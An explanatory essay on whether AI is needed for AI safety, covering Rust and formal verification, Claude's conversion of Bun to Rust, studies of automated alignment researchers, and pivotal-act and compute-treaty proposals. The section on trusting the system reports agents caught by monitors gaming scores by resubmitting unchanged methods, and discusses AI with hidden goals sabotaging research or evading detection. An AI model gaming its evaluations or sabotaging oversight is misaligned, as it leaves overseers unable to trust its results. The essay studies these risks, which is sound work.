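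Vander Stoep also compares the two kinds of code. Google had found one potential memory flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++. A single flaw is weak evidence, and people have had much longer to search the old code. But even if Google found another 20 flaws in the Rust code, it would still have about 240 times fewer per line than the C and C++ code.

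Google began this work before AI could write much useful code, and using Rust hasn't slowed development. Reviewers spend about 25% less time on changes in Rust, and developers have to undo medium and large changes about a quarter as often. But Rust doesn't protect against stolen passwords or badly chosen rules about who may see a file.

Formal verification can rule out more kinds of flaw. Engineers write down exactly what a program should do, then prove mathematically that it does so. In 2009 an Australian team finished such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system. The proof took about 20 person-years and covered 8,700 lines of code. At that rate, verifying a program of half a million lines would take more than a thousand person-years, so hardly anyone tries.

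AI could probably help defenders most here, because models have become very good at writing proofs that Lean and similar checkers can confirm. People still have to describe correctly what the program should do, and a proof doesn't cover dangers they left out of the description.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

The recent conversion of Bun to Rust shows what AI adds when the solution is already known. Bun is a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in a year without AI. He used Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory themselves. The code had grown to 535,496 lines, and he was tired of fixing crashes and memory leaks one at a time.

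*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude converted all of Bun to Rust in 11 days in May. Sumner first spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude, then tried them on three files. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. One copy translated a file, two looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. The compiler then found about 16,000 errors, which the copies also fixed. Sumner adopted the new version once it had passed all of Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks.

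The work cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. If each engineer cost $250,000, AI was four or five times cheaper and more than 30 times faster. The conversion is known to have introduced 19 faults, all since fixed, and the new version fixes 128 old ones.

These figures come from an interested party, since Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun. But the new version does run outside his tests. Willison looked inside his own copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust files.

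Sumner estimates that three people could have converted Bun without AI, but he says "We never would've done that", since it would have meant a year without new features or other repairs. AI made a known remedy practical enough for him to use, which people hope it will also do for clean energy. The conversion took a general-purpose model, a compiler that people designed, and an unusually thorough set of tests. Many old programs in banks and power stations have nothing like those tests, so somebody would have to write them first.

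The claim that defenders need AI is most convincing for the huge amount of C and C++ code that nobody will convert to memory-safe languages soon. Attackers can use AI to search all of it for vulnerabilities at once, and human reviewers can't keep up. For that code, defenders probably need models about as good as the attackers' models. Attackers have so far used existing general-purpose models, so this doesn't show that defenders need AGI.

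### Is alignment too hard for people alone?

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argues that its existing methods depended on people supervising AI, and that people won't be able to reliably supervise systems much smarter than themselves. OpenAI therefore planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast computing power to multiply its work. The company promised the project 20% of the computing power it had already secured, and gave itself four years to solve the problem.

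The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". The idea of using AI for safety research survived, largely because AI also speeds up the work of making AI more capable, so safety research done without it falls behind.

Whether safety research falls too far behind depends on the deadline. Suppose making the next system safe takes 300 person-years of research and 100 people can do it, so they need three years. If a company wants to release the system in one year, AI has to do two-thirds of the work. The company could instead wait two more years, as the people who called for a slower pace in 2026 might suggest, or somebody could hire another 200 researchers. The field is small enough that a serious attempt to enlarge it might help substantially,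 although new people need training and some of the work has to happen in sequence.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) asked whether AI can help alignment research keep up with advances in AI. Its agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, which imitates the problem of people supervising something smarter than themselves. Anthropic says the agents outperformed human researchers.

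A larger study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, followed in August. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that researchers already have tests for, including deception, flattering users, inventing facts and helping with harmful requests. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours trying to fix a small open model. An agent read earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results. After a monitoring program approved the code, the agent trained the model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program scored it. The agents could see each other's results, but they weren't allowed to copy good behaviour from a stronger model or train on the tests.

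The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (1 − old score)

A model that went from 0.4 to 0.7 would therefore score 0.5. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. That mean is zero if any score is zero, so the agents couldn't succeed by improving on some tests and ignoring another.

The agents improved the models on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. This is good evidence that the agents did more than learn to pass particular tests.

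The comparison with people is less impressive than it first appears. Twenty-eight safety researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in the field, each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and their ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the people couldn't test and improve their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Anthropic says the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people 20%, but the figure for people is an average over six people's ideas. By Anthropic's account, the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best of those six. Chen and colleagues agree this isn't a direct comparison. In the later version of their paper, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they drop the word "reliably" from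 the title and call the human ideas "one-shot".

The fixes may also have done some harm. The study rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its check could miss a drop of about 11 points. The models got worse at following exact instructions in all ten cases, and by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. Anthropic's summary is too generous in saying that the fixes didn't degrade capabilities.

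Another part of the study is closer to OpenAI's original plan, in which AI would align something stronger than itself. Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, using about 2,400 training examples. It closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. However, the two models are close in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, and the early version had already received some alignment training. A superintelligence might be much further ahead of the AI trying to align it.

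AI is cheaper for this kind of work, at about $4 an hour in computing fees compared with the $150 the study paid people. That doesn't show that people couldn't do it, because the 28 researchers didn't get 48 hours, a chip and 150 attempts.

### Trusting the system that does the work

Anyone who uses AI for safety research has to trust the AI that does the work. An AI with hidden goals could sabotage the research to protect them. In the August study, monitors caught the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these agents had only resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a higher score by luck, and no such attempt became a reported result. Chen and colleagues warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and a future system might.

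*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that the plan could fail even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything. Under the plan, people satisfy themselves that one system is safe, that system helps to show that the next one is safe, and so on up to superintelligence. At each step, somebody has to use the results of many experiments to estimate the danger, and no test shows whether that estimate is right. Developers also train AI to produce work that people approve of, so its remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones that people miss.

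They are particularly concerned about how evidence from several tests is combined. Suppose five tests each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests fail independently, the chance that all five miss it is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000. If they share a blind spot, perhaps because copies of the same model designed them all, that chance could be as high as 10%. A company that wrongly assumed the tests were independent could therefore underestimate it by a factor of 10,000.

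People make such mistakes too, and scientists usually correct them by trying again. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that this will work for a superintelligence, because the first serious mistake might leave no chance to try again. They don't rule out using AI for alignment research, but they want developers to find ways to train it on work that people can't easily judge, and say there has been little progress on this so far. An AI with no goals of its own, like Bengio's Scientist AI, would reduce the worry about sabotage but not the worry about shared blind spots.

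Chen and colleagues say that their August study doesn't answer this objection. They chose failures that existing tests can measure because that work is safer to automate. AI may well turn out to be necessary for addressing the other failures, but it is also hardest to tell there whether its help is any good.

### An AI to stop other AIs

Even if a careful company learned to build a safe superintelligence, a careless company could build an unsafe one a year later. Yudkowsky calls the remedy a "pivotal act", a single large action that changes the world's long-term prospects, in this case by stopping everyone else from building AI that would kill people. His usual example is an AI that destroys all the world's powerful AI chips. He says this isn't what he would actually do, and that he uses the example only to illustrate how much power the act would need.

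In *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no weak AI could perform a "pivotal act", meaning one that stops every other developer from building an AI that destroys the world. The AI would have to be weak enough to be safe without a solution to alignment, yet strong enough to perform the act. The act would also have to be something people couldn't already do without AI. He thought nobody had named such an act because none exists.

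His last requirement is a necessity claim. A program that helps inspectors find hidden data centres is probably safe, but it won't stop anyone unless governments act on what it finds, and governments willing to do that could send inspectors today. An AI that could shut down the data centres against their owners' wishes would have to overcome armies and security services, and a mistake in the goals of such a powerful system could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

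The argument rests partly on a failed search, which doesn't prove that there is nothing to find. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in 2022 that looking for one decisive act was a mistake. He argued that many modest systems could each help a little, by speeding up alignment research, showing convincingly that the danger is real, or doing the profitable things that would otherwise let a dangerous AI grow quickly. This is more plausible now that AI does some useful alignment research, though these systems would still have to be ready before the careless company was. Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, objected that a company planning a pivotal act would frighten its rivals and governments, who might then race to build their own AI or attack the company.

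Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, had proposed something more permanent in 2012. His "AI nanny" would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but connected to surveillance systems around the world and in control of many robots. It would stop people from developing dangerous technologies, including stronger AI, while they worked out what they wanted from the future. Its designers would make it strongly reluctant to change its own goals or do things most people opposed, and it would hand over control within 200 years.

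Goertzel presented the AI nanny as an idea worth considering seriously, and thought a mildly superhuman system might be easier to make safe than an unlimited one. That may be true, but its builders would still have to get its goals right before giving it more power than any government has ever had. They would also have to build it before anyone built a dangerous rival, so Goertzel's plan, like the pivotal act, depends on someone winning the race it is meant to end.

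### Limits on computing power

Governments could instead agree to stop anyone from building dangerous AI. Computing power is probably the easiest part of AI to control. Nvidia designs most of the best chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of them, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Large data centres are also hard to hide because they use so much electricity. Under a treaty, governments could register the chips, send inspectors to the data centres and forbid training that uses more than a set amount of computing power.

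Proposals differ widely on that amount. Aguirre's cap is 10^27 operations for training a model, about 50 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Yudkowsky now campaigns for a treaty himself, and a draft his institute published in November 2025 would set the limit at 10^24, about a twentieth of the GPT-4 estimate. Nobody knows how much computation makes a model dangerous, so the stricter limit is safer, but it would also rule out far more of the AI that would be useful.

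People who expect a treaty to fail have good reasons. Developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. If the amount needed halved every eight months, as one well-known estimate suggests, then after ten years a training run within the cap could produce a model that would have needed more than 30,000 times as much computing at the start. Progress would probably be slower under a cap, since researchers also need a lot of computing to test their ideas. Even so, governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well. Governments also want AI for their armies, and a country that cheated could gain a decisive lead. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them.

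Arms control has also done better than people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The nuclear treaty has inspectors, unlike the biological one. AI chips are probably closer to uranium than to germs in how easily they could be inspected, because making them takes a huge industry.

Supporters of a treaty, in turn, expect the other plan to fail because it requires a company to build the most powerful system in the world and have it work properly the first time, using alignment methods that don't exist yet. Everyone else would also have to trust the company with that system.

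A failed treaty would also return countries roughly to the race they are in now, perhaps with one that cheated in the lead, whereas if an all-powerful guardian goes wrong, there may be no second attempt. Suppose a treaty has a 30% chance of lasting and a guardian has a 50% chance of being safe. Building the guardian at once succeeds 50% of the time. Trying the treaty first, and building the guardian only if the treaty fails, succeeds 30% + 70% × 50% = 65% of the time. The treaty should therefore come first even though it is less likely to work, unless dangerous AI is so close that there is time for only one plan, or a failed treaty would leave someone less trustworthy in control of the guardian.
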